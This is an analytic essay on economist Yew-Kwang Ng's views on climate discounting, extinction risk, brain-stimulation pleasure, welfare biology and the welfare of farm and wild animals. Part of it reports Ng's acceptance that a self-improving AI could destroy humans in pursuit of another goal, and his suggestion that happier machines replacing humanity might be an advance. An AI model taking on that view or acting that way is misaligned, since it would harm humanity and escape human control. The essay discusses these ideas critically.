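In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern's review for the British government called for early and strong action on climate change. His critics mainly disputed how to compare consumption now with consumption later. Economists usually do this with a discount rate, r = δ + ηg, where δ is the yearly discount on future welfare, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Stern's figures give 0.1% + 1 × 2% = 2.1%, while Nordhaus preferred 5.5%. Preventing $1 million of damage in 200 years is worth about $16,000 today at 2.1%, but only about $22 at 5.5%.

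Ng sides with the critics on this question. He puts the discount rate at about 5–6% because he thinks extra consumption does little for people who are already comfortable. Yet he wants stronger action than Stern did, because emission cuts may also affect whether future people exist at all. If they never exist, all their happiness is lost rather than just some of their income, and Ng discounts future happiness by less than 0.01% a year.

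He compared three invented futures:

| | Growth, years 1–100 | Growth, years 101–200 | Yearly extinction risk after year 200 | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% | 1% | 0.04% | 3,412 |
| Emission cuts that affect only consumption | 1.5% | 1.52% | 0.04% | 3,396 |
| Stronger cuts that also reduce extinction risk | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.03% | 5,014 |

Ng's numbers make emission cuts look slightly harmful if they affect only consumption, and hugely beneficial if they also reduce the risk of extinction. He chose the numbers to illustrate his point and did not take them from climate science. Almost all of the gain comes from assuming that the cuts lower the yearly risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points forever. A critic can accept the method but doubt that any climate policy would do that.

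In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), Ng added that a higher risk of extinction can make people either more or less willing to act. If a bushfire threatens your house, you have less reason to redecorate but more reason to clear the brush around it. The amount of danger that would remain also matters. In the earlier illustration, cutting the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.05% added 1,000 years of welfare. If other dangers that nobody can prevent raised the risk to 1%, the same cut would lower it only to 0.95%, and the expected future would grow from 100 years to about 105.

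The sacrifice may be modest. Ng calculated that if incomes grow by 1.4% a year instead of 1.5%, people in 300 years will be 65 times as rich as we are instead of 87 times.

Ng proposes paying for this with a tax on emissions, which he defended in a 2004 paper. Ideally, the tax on a tonne of carbon dioxide would equal the harm it does, but nobody can estimate that well because the harm stretches over centuries. The cost of cutting or absorbing another tonne is much easier to estimate. If a government already thinks it worth spending $50 to do this, Ng says it should charge polluters at least $50 for each tonne they emit. He also showed that, in most cases, the revenue would more than cover the best level of spending on reducing pollution. The surplus would be easiest to achieve while emissions are high and would shrink as they approached zero, because there would be less to tax.

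Other economists have taken up the distinction between poorer descendants and no descendants. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, for example, treats a fall in social welfare to zero as human extinction. Ng told Wiblin that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had written to congratulate him on his 2016 paper. But extinction is still an unusual subject in economics. In a May 2026 speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the speaker said economists neglect it because their tools suit small changes and risks they can price.

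### Is climate change the right priority?

Wiblin asked about nuclear war, new diseases and artificial intelligence, which are the main concerns of many people who accept Ng's argument. Ng said that he needed to study them more and might change his mind. He put climate change first because preventing it would almost certainly do good even if it never threatened human survival. Wiblin agreed that burning less coal would save many lives by reducing air pollution.

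The side benefits of cutting emissions are a good reason to do it, but reducing other risks has similar benefits. Better disease monitoring would help against ordinary flu as well as a pandemic that could kill everyone. The side benefits also give governments a reason to act on climate change even if they ignore extinction, so an extra dollar might do more for survival if spent on other risks.

Current evidence does not support ranking climate change first as a direct cause of extinction. In his lecture, Ng cited research by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber on heat that the human body cannot survive. They estimated in 2010 that such heat would begin to appear in some regions at about 7°C of global warming and would cover most of where people now live at 11–12°C. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C this century. Toby Ord, whose book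 Ng had read before publication, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, counting permanent collapse as well as extinction. He gave the same figure for nuclear war, but 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. These are one philosopher's judgements, and nobody can check them against past cases.

Climate change could also cause harm indirectly, through famine, war or the collapse of governments. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp notes that a 1988 conference in Toronto ranked the climate threat second only to global nuclear war, which on recent estimates could kill more than five billion people. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), he and his co-authors argued that researchers had studied the worst outcomes too little to rule them out. This supports Ng's refusal to treat the risk as zero, but it does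 not support his ranking.

Ng discussed AI more fully in the written version of his lecture, which came out two months after the podcast. He accepted that a system able to improve itself might quickly surpass humans and destroy them in pursuit of some other goal. But he thought AI was far from this stage and compared existing programs to pocket calculators. He doubted that a machine without feelings could really want anything, and thought machine feelings were at least many centuries away, if possible at all. He also feared that early regulation would delay large benefits. He would therefore leave most of the problem for later, though he did not want to discourage researchers already working on it.

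Ng's estimate of the timing looks poor in 2026, when AI systems already do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. His argument about feelings was weak from the start. He conceded that a machine can pursue a target without feelings, as a guided missile does, and said only that people would probably find such accidents easier to handle. He said it would take "many centuries" partly because nobody understands how feelings arise even in humans, but that lack of understanding is no basis for a timeline. He also applied a stricter standard to climate change, saying that a 1% chance of a bomb on a plane is enough to make people change flights. The economist Growiec, for example, draws the opposite conclusion in *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024) and suggests more public funding for AI safety research now.

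Ng thinks that if machines could feel, and could be much happier than humans, it might be an advance for them to replace us, as the evolution of humans from apes was. This follows from his view that only happiness matters. He considers human extinction terrible because of the happiness it would prevent, and he has no separate reason to want the survivors to be human.

### Stimulating the brain for pleasure

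Ng's favourite way to make people much happier is to stimulate the brain directly. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and noticed that one rat kept returning to the place where it had received a current. When they gave rats a lever that switched on the current, some pressed it hundreds of times an hour. Researchers later found similar sites in the human brain.

Ng told Wiblin and Harris that the pleasure of direct brain stimulation stays intense, whereas most pleasures fade as we get more of them. He attributes the difference to evolution. An animal that never tired of eating would eat too much, so the pleasure of food evolved to wear off. Our ancestors never had electrodes in their brains, so no selection pressure limited the pleasure of direct stimulation. He wants researchers to develop a safe brain stimulation device for everyone, and expects it to reduce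 depression, crime and the use of hard drugs.

The evolutionary argument would also apply to heroin, which acts on the brain without passing through the senses and which our ancestors did not inject. Yet heroin users need larger and larger doses. Ng's better evidence is that animals will press for stimulation for years without slowing down, but this shows only that they keep wanting it.

Wiblin asked whether stimulation might be compelling without being enjoyable. Ng replied that, according to the reports he knew, people enjoy it very much, and that he would volunteer to try it.

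The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades studying the difference between wanting and liking. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, so researchers can observe liking without relying on how hard a rat works for food. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated a part of the hypothalamus that makes rats eat. The rats ate more, but their faces showed no extra liking for the food and sometimes more distaste. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger once thought to produce pleasure, will not seek food, but they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths.

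The human evidence is mixed. In 1963 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a man who could stimulate several parts of his own brain with buttons. The man said one button felt good, but the one he pressed most made him irritable. It made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, and he kept pressing it to try to do so. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an implant for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. The stimulation produced erotic feelings, but also anxiety.

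Other patients did enjoy the stimulation. Surgeons have seen people smile and laugh during stimulation near the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported on a woman with severe depression who felt joy during stimulation and improved with an implant that responded to her brain activity. But controlled trials of implants for depression have had mixed results, and relief from an illness is weak evidence of what a healthy person would feel. Elsa Fouragnan and colleagues have since used ultrasound to reach the nucleus accumbens of healthy volunteers without surgery. The ultrasound changed how strongly rewards influenced the volunteers' choices, which again is closer to wanting than to liking.

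Stimulation can therefore be pleasant, but Ng cannot infer pleasure from how often a person or a rat presses a button. Berridge has also found small areas in rats' brains where certain drugs increase the signs of liking, so a device aimed at such areas might do what Ng hopes. To test this, researchers would have to ask people how they feel during and after stimulation, and compare the answers with what people report about other pleasures.

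If the device did work, people might use it too much. Ng suggested supplying electricity for it only between 7 and 10 in the evening, so that people would still go to work, but anyone with a battery could get around this. He has also played down the danger of addiction, noting that some human patients stimulated themselves for no more than half an hour a day. That is reassuring, but it also suggests that their pleasure was less overwhelming than the rats' behaviour implies.

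### Genetic engineering and a more valuable future

Stimulation can give people only as much pleasure as their brains allow. Ng hopes that genetic engineering will eventually raise this limit, though he would be more careful with it than with stimulation because, as Wiblin said, it is easier to switch off a current than to change someone's genes back. Ng relies on twin studies by David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who concluded that a person's usual level of happiness is largely genetic. Later studies have generally found a smaller genetic share, spread over many genes that each have a tiny effect. Twin studies also examine differences among people alive today, so they cannot show whether anyone could be far happier than the happiest of them.

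These hopes strengthen Ng's case against extinction. If future people will be ten times as happy as we are, extinction would destroy ten times as much happiness. Ng tested this by letting welfare grow faster in his three invented futures. After year 200, for example, it grew by 0.02% a year instead of 0.01%. His printed results mistakenly leave the far-future figure for business as usual unchanged. With that figure corrected using his own formula, the gain from stronger emission cuts rises from about 1,600 units to about 4,900.

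In his lecture, Ng wrote that the same technologies make both a very happy future and an early extinction more likely, so they could raise or lower expected welfare depending on how well people handle the risks. He would continue the research but leave drastic changes to human genes for the distant future.

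## Whether animals suffer more than they enjoy

Ng's case against extinction assumes that most human lives are happy on balance, which he thinks surveys have shown. He doubts that most animals' lives are. He told Carpendale, in *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering* (2013), that he used to read about biology after dinner for fun, and noticed that biologists studied almost everything about animals except their welfare. He spent at least three times as long on the resulting paper as on any he had published before. He considers the paper more important for reducing suffering than all his work in economics, but the biologists he sent it to did not reply.

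In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), Ng proposed a new science, welfare biology, which would study living things and their environment with respect to their welfare. Its first questions would be which species are capable of welfare, whether their welfare is positive or negative, and how to increase it. Ng argued that these are questions of fact. It is hard to find out whether a hen is suffering, but the answer does not depend on anyone's values. People need a value judgement only when they decide what to do about it.

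### Which animals can feel

Ng wanted to identify affective sentients, beings that can feel good or bad and not merely perceive. The human brain makes up 2–3% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so he argues that evolution would have eliminated consciousness if it did not help animals survive and reproduce. Noticing a predator helps an animal only if it responds, so consciousness must help by changing what the animal does. Ng thinks it does this by influencing the animal's choices through pleasure and pain. An animal whose genes fix all its responses has no choices to make, so consciousness would waste energy. Ng concludes that only species with flexible behaviour can be conscious.

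This argument can rule species out, but Ng needs two more assumptions to conclude that a flexible species has feelings: that flexible species are conscious, and that consciousness affects behaviour only through pleasure and pain. He admits that the second needs more study. He supports the first by saying that it is hard to imagine an unconscious organism choosing so freely. That was never strong evidence, and it is weaker now that computer programs respond flexibly to situations nobody planned for.

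The paper's examples show how hard the test is to apply. A frog swallows small things that move, but may starve when surrounded by insects that keep still. A goose that sees an egg outside her nest rolls it back with her bill, which looks intelligent. But geese also retrieve ping-pong balls, batteries and beer bottles, and if someone takes the egg away after the goose has reached for it, she still carefully completes the rolling motion back to the nest. Some biologists concluded that the goose was running a mindless program.

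Ng replied that he had once driven for so long with the choke out that the noise frightened him, and afterwards he made a habit of checking it. Sometimes he saw that the choke was already in and pushed it anyway. By the standard applied to the goose, he was not conscious either. His story is a good reason not to rule out consciousness in the goose, but it also makes the test much less useful. One rigid habit doesn't prove that an animal lacks consciousness, so a biologist who wants to rule out consciousness in a species has to show that all its behaviour is rigid.

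In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Ng relied instead on a 2014 study of crayfish. As he described it, crayfish that could not escape their surroundings released a chemical that human brains release when people worry. If crayfish can worry, he said, then almost certainly all vertebrates can. The researchers wrote more cautiously of "anxiety-like behavior" controlled by serotonin. A shared chemical makes a shared feeling more likely, but serotonin has many functions in many animals, and a crayfish could show the behaviour without the feeling. The step from crayfish to all vertebrates also assumes that feelings become more likely the closer a species is to us. This assumption is a reasonable rough guide, but it does not follow from his theory.

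Ng does not think we need to be sure that newly hatched animals suffer. He told Carpendale that even a 0.1% chance would matter enormously, because there are so many of them. He once suggested to Peter Singer a ban on window screens that trap insects indoors. Singer did not disagree, but said most people would dismiss the idea that insects feel anything.

### Why Ng thought there was more suffering

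Ng told Wiblin that most animals have negative welfare. When Wiblin asked why, Ng said it was too complicated to explain. The 1995 paper gives two arguments.

Ng's simpler argument is about the number of offspring. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs at a time, and a common scallop about two million. If a population is stable, each female leaves on average only one daughter that survives to breed. Nearly all the others starve or are eaten, most of them long before they can mate, and Ng found it hard to imagine that such a life could be good.

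The second argument is about why evolution produced suffering. An animal tries harder to find food or a mate if success feels much better than failure. Its motivation depends on the gap between the two, which is the enjoyment of success (E) plus the suffering of failure (S). Both feelings use energy. Ng assumes that they take the same amount of energy to produce and that each extra unit of feeling takes more energy than the last.

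Suppose a feeling of strength 10 takes 100 units of resources to produce, a feeling of strength 5 takes 25, and a species needs a gap of 10 between how success and failure feel. Producing the whole gap through enjoyment would take 100 units, while combining enjoyment of strength 5 for success with suffering of strength 5 for failure would take only 50. Ng says this is why starving hurts and is not just less pleasant than eating.

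That calculation assumes one failure for each success. If four animals fail for each one that succeeds, suffering costs four times as much in total, so it is cheaper to rely more on enjoyment. The cheapest combination is now 8 units of enjoyment and 2 of suffering, which costs 64 + 4 × 4 = 80. In general, with n failures for each success, the cheapest combination satisfies

nE′ = S′

where E′ is the extra enjoyment from spending slightly more on enjoyment, and S′ is the extra suffering from spending slightly more on suffering. Ng was surprised to find a kind of fairness in this. In species where failure is more common, each failure hurts less compared with the pleasure of success.

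But there are also more failures. Ng compared the two totals on a cost curve and concluded that the failures' combined suffering (nS) must be greater than the enjoyment of the one success. He called this the Buddhist Premise.

### The error

The example above contradicts Ng's conclusion, because four failures at 2 units each make 8 units of suffering and the one success brings 8 units of enjoyment. The equation nE′ = S′ is right, but his conclusion does not follow from it. Groff and Ng (2019) corrected the mistake in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*

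Let feeling equal cost raised to the power a. For any a between 0 and 1 the curve is concave, meaning that it flattens as cost rises, which is all Ng had required. This is what happens with four failures for each success, if we set the suffering of each failure at 1:

| a | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of the four failures | Enjoyment ÷ suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
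| 1/2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 64 | 4 | 16 |

Groff and Ng use a = 3/4 as their counterexample, and the other two rows follow from the same equation.

Replacing n in nS > E with S′/E′ gives the correct condition, SS′ > EE′. Each side is half the slope of the squared function, with suffering on the left and enjoyment on the right. The cost is lower for each failure than for each success, so total suffering is greater than total enjoyment if the squared function also flattens as cost rises. In the table, this happens only when a is below 1/2. Whether real species meet the condition is unknown because nobody knows what a unit of pain costs an animal.

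Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, which they thought might be the most plausible. People judge the lengths of lines this way, finding it about as easy to tell 10 cm from 11 cm as 100 cm from 110 cm. But the resources needed to produce a feeling may follow a different rule from the perception of length.

Even with a logarithmic curve, whether suffering exceeds enjoyment depends on the average cost per animal. Suppose feeling equals the natural logarithm of cost plus 1, again with four failures for each success. If the average cost is 1 unit, total enjoyment is 1.61 and total suffering is 0.89. If it is 3 units, enjoyment is 2.30 and suffering is 3.67. Groff and Ng suggest that a higher average cost may mean more intense experience, in which case animals with more intense feelings would be worse off on balance. They add that the same feeling may have a higher cost in larger animals,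 which would weaken this conclusion.

Ng's claim to Wiblin, that most animals have negative welfare, differs slightly from the Buddhist Premise. It still holds in the corrected model, even where enjoyment is 16 times as great as suffering, because four out of five animals fail. But it holds only because the model assumes that animals that fail experience nothing but suffering, which Ng did not prove.

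The journal received the correction on 24 July 2018, two days before the episode appeared. Ng may have recorded the interview before he knew about the error, and he warned Wiblin that the result depended on axioms that might be false. In 2013 he had put the probability of the Buddhist Premise above 50%. Groff and Ng concluded that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to favour either answer.

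### What wild lives may be like

In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) complain that many writers still cite the original result and ignore the correction. They argue that wild animals' lives may well be good on balance.

Browning and Veit begin with how animals die. Most predators kill quickly, because live prey may escape. Fear can also dull pain. Rats exposed to cats become less sensitive to it, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reverses the effect. Even a bad death usually takes up little of a long life. Before that, an animal may enjoy eating, resting in a warm den, playing and exploring. Browning and Veit suggest that simply being alive may feel mildly good. They also point out that animals that avoid predators' hunting grounds may be cautious without being constantly afraid.

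These points are weaker for animals that die within days of hatching, so Browning and Veit discuss a cod that lays two million eggs, of which two survive to adulthood. They assume that 10% hatch, that the young have 10% of an adult's capacity to feel, and that each suffers for 10 seconds before it dies. This adds up to about 2.3 days of extreme suffering at full adult intensity. The two survivors live for 16 years each. If their lives are only a thousandth as good as the suffering is bad, their enjoyment still outweighs it by about five to one. (Browning and Veit say more than eight to one, but their figures do not give that.)

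The example shows that a few long lives can outweigh a huge number of short ones, but not that they do. If each young cod suffers for a minute instead of 10 seconds, suffering again exceeds enjoyment. Browning and Veit accept that intuition can support either side and that only measurement can settle the question.

### Who should measure it, and how

Soryl and colleagues argued in 2021 for making welfare biology a field. Veit and Browning (2021), in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, replied that no new discipline is needed, because scientists who study the welfare of farm and zoo animals already have methods they could extend to wild animals. Veit and Browning thought biologists had ignored Ng's paper partly because it contained no data and hardly engaged with animal welfare science. They agreed with Ng that the subject deserves study, so the dispute is mostly about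 who should do it. They have the stronger case on methods, but before Ng few animal welfare scientists were asking about wild animals.

Methods for measuring animal welfare still need much work. According to *Harnessing the gut microbiome*, scientists have not agreed on an objective measure of welfare even for captive animals. Biologists who study wild animals often measure stress hormones because samples are easy to collect, and gut bacteria may become another indicator. *Quantifying and categorising the animal welfare impacts caused by biological invasions* presents a framework called AWICIS for assessing the harm that introduced species do to other animals. The paper's data on birds and ants come mostly from high-income regions, and physical injuries and changes in behaviour are easier to find in published studies than physiological signs.

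Such indicators can show that one situation is worse than another, which is enough to choose between two ways of controlling an invasive species. But they cannot answer Ng's second question. A stress hormone shows that an animal's body is reacting, but not how bad the animal feels, and a list of harms leaves out whatever the animal enjoys.

### Helping wild animals

Ng's answer to his third question was that animals could be better off with fewer births. Suppose an adult has ten offspring, of which three survive. If each survivor's life is worth 2 units and each early death costs 1, the total is 6 − 7 = −1. With five offspring and two survivors, it is 4 − 3 = +1. In a standard model of competing species, the birth rate does not affect the long-run population, so Ng thought that fewer births could prevent early deaths without reducing the number of animals. But the model treats the number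 of animals a habitat can support as independent of the birth rate, and in nature the two may be connected.

Ng did not want anyone to try to reduce the suffering of wild animals soon, because doing so could damage whole ecosystems. He hoped that science would eventually make it safe, so he opposed strict limits on animal experiments, though he wanted to end unnecessary pain in laboratories. Under this position, some animals would suffer now for a benefit to other animals that may never come.

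If most wild animals' lives are bad, destroying habitats could reduce suffering because fewer animals would be born. The writer Brian Tomasik has argued that habitat loss generally does reduce suffering. Ng rejected habitat destruction in *Utilitarianism generalized to include animals* (2016) because he hoped people would one day be able to improve animals' lives, and because environmental destruction threatens human survival. Since the correction, he has had the simpler reason that these lives may not be bad. Groff and Ng recommend more research and suggest that in the meantime people should judge conservation by its known effects on humans.

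### Farm animals first

Ng would start with farm animals, because people know more about their suffering, cause it themselves, and can reduce it cheaply without disturbing an ecosystem. In 1995 he suggested that giving overcrowded chickens and pigs 50% more space might reduce their suffering enormously and raise the price of meat only slightly.

Farmers object that this would ruin them. Ng (2024) answers in *Welfare economics*, which Open Access Government published as a commercial profile, that competition already keeps their profits at a normal level. If every farm has to provide larger cages, prices rise to cover the cost and profits eventually return to normal. Ng adds that people in rich countries eat too much meat, so a higher price might make them healthier. He would help the poor by raising their incomes. The argument about profits is sound for farms that stay in business, but if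 people buy less meat, some farms will close. Farmers could also lose sales to countries with lower standards, so Ng has suggested import duties.

Ng is too confident in thinking that moving chickens from factory farms to free range would almost certainly give them good lives. Studies of laying hens have found lower mortality in cages with perches and nest boxes than in any other system. Survival is not the same as happiness, but it is part of a good life.

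Ng's favourite example of a cheap reform is a ban on cutting live eels in half, which he saw fishmongers do in Hong Kong in 1997. The front halves kept wriggling, which showed customers that the fish was fresh. When Ng objected, one fishmonger replied that he would suffer too if he could not sell his fish. Ng answered that the practice helps a seller only by drawing customers away from other sellers. A seller who stopped alone might lose business, but if the law stopped all of them, they would sell about as much as before. Ng proposed the ban in a Hong Kong magazine, without success.

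The same reasoning applies to whipping racehorses, since a ban would slow them all by about the same amount. It applies slightly less well to the eels, because some customers might buy pork instead. But the loss would probably be small, and there is experimental evidence that the eels suffer. According to *The Great Fish Pain Debate* in Issues in Science and Technology, a researcher named Schulz compared the stress of eels slaughtered with and without anaesthetic, concluded that they feel pain, and recommended stunning them before slaughter.

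### Eating animals that have had good lives

Wiblin asked whether it would be better to replace meat altogether, because people cannot be trusted to treat animals well. Ng disagreed. He said that if a farm chicken enjoys its life on balance, it is better for the chicken to have that life than none, and it would not exist if nobody ate chicken. This follows from his view that each additional happy life is a gain.

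Ng eats meat. He told Wiblin that he admired people who gave it up on moral grounds but was "too selfish" to do so. He also said that improving farm animals' lives was more important than giving up meat. But a person can do both, and his argument covers only animals with good lives. In 2013 he had described farm animals' welfare as probably very negative, so by his own reasoning buying ordinary factory-farmed chicken does harm.

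Wiblin doubted that people would pay for better treatment or that governments would require it. Ng thought most farmers would comply if a reasonably competent government enforced the right laws. Since 2012, the European Union has required cages for laying hens to provide at least 750 square centimetres per bird, slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper, along with litter, perches and a nest box. This shows that reform is possible, but the law is still far from guaranteeing hens a good life. Some of Ng's critics wanted to abolish the poultry industry or persuade people to become vegan. He replied that this would take a very long time, and that people could work to reduce cruelty in the meantime.

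Wiblin also worried that killing an animal might be wrong even if it had lived well. Clark (2016) similarly objects that killing farm animals is "at least not a neutral act". Ng gave his usual answer, that rights matter only because they protect welfare. On that view, killing a happy chicken is a loss because it would have gone on enjoying its life, but replacing it with an equally happy chicken can make up for the loss. Someone who thinks the first chicken had a claim to its own life will not accept that the replacement makes up for killing it.

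Wiblin had said only that killing might be wrong. In reply, Ng explained what follows from his theory, but not what to do if the theory is mistaken. He takes seriously a 0.1% chance that tadpoles suffer, yet he gave Wiblin no reason to ignore a similar chance that it is wrong to kill a happy animal for food.
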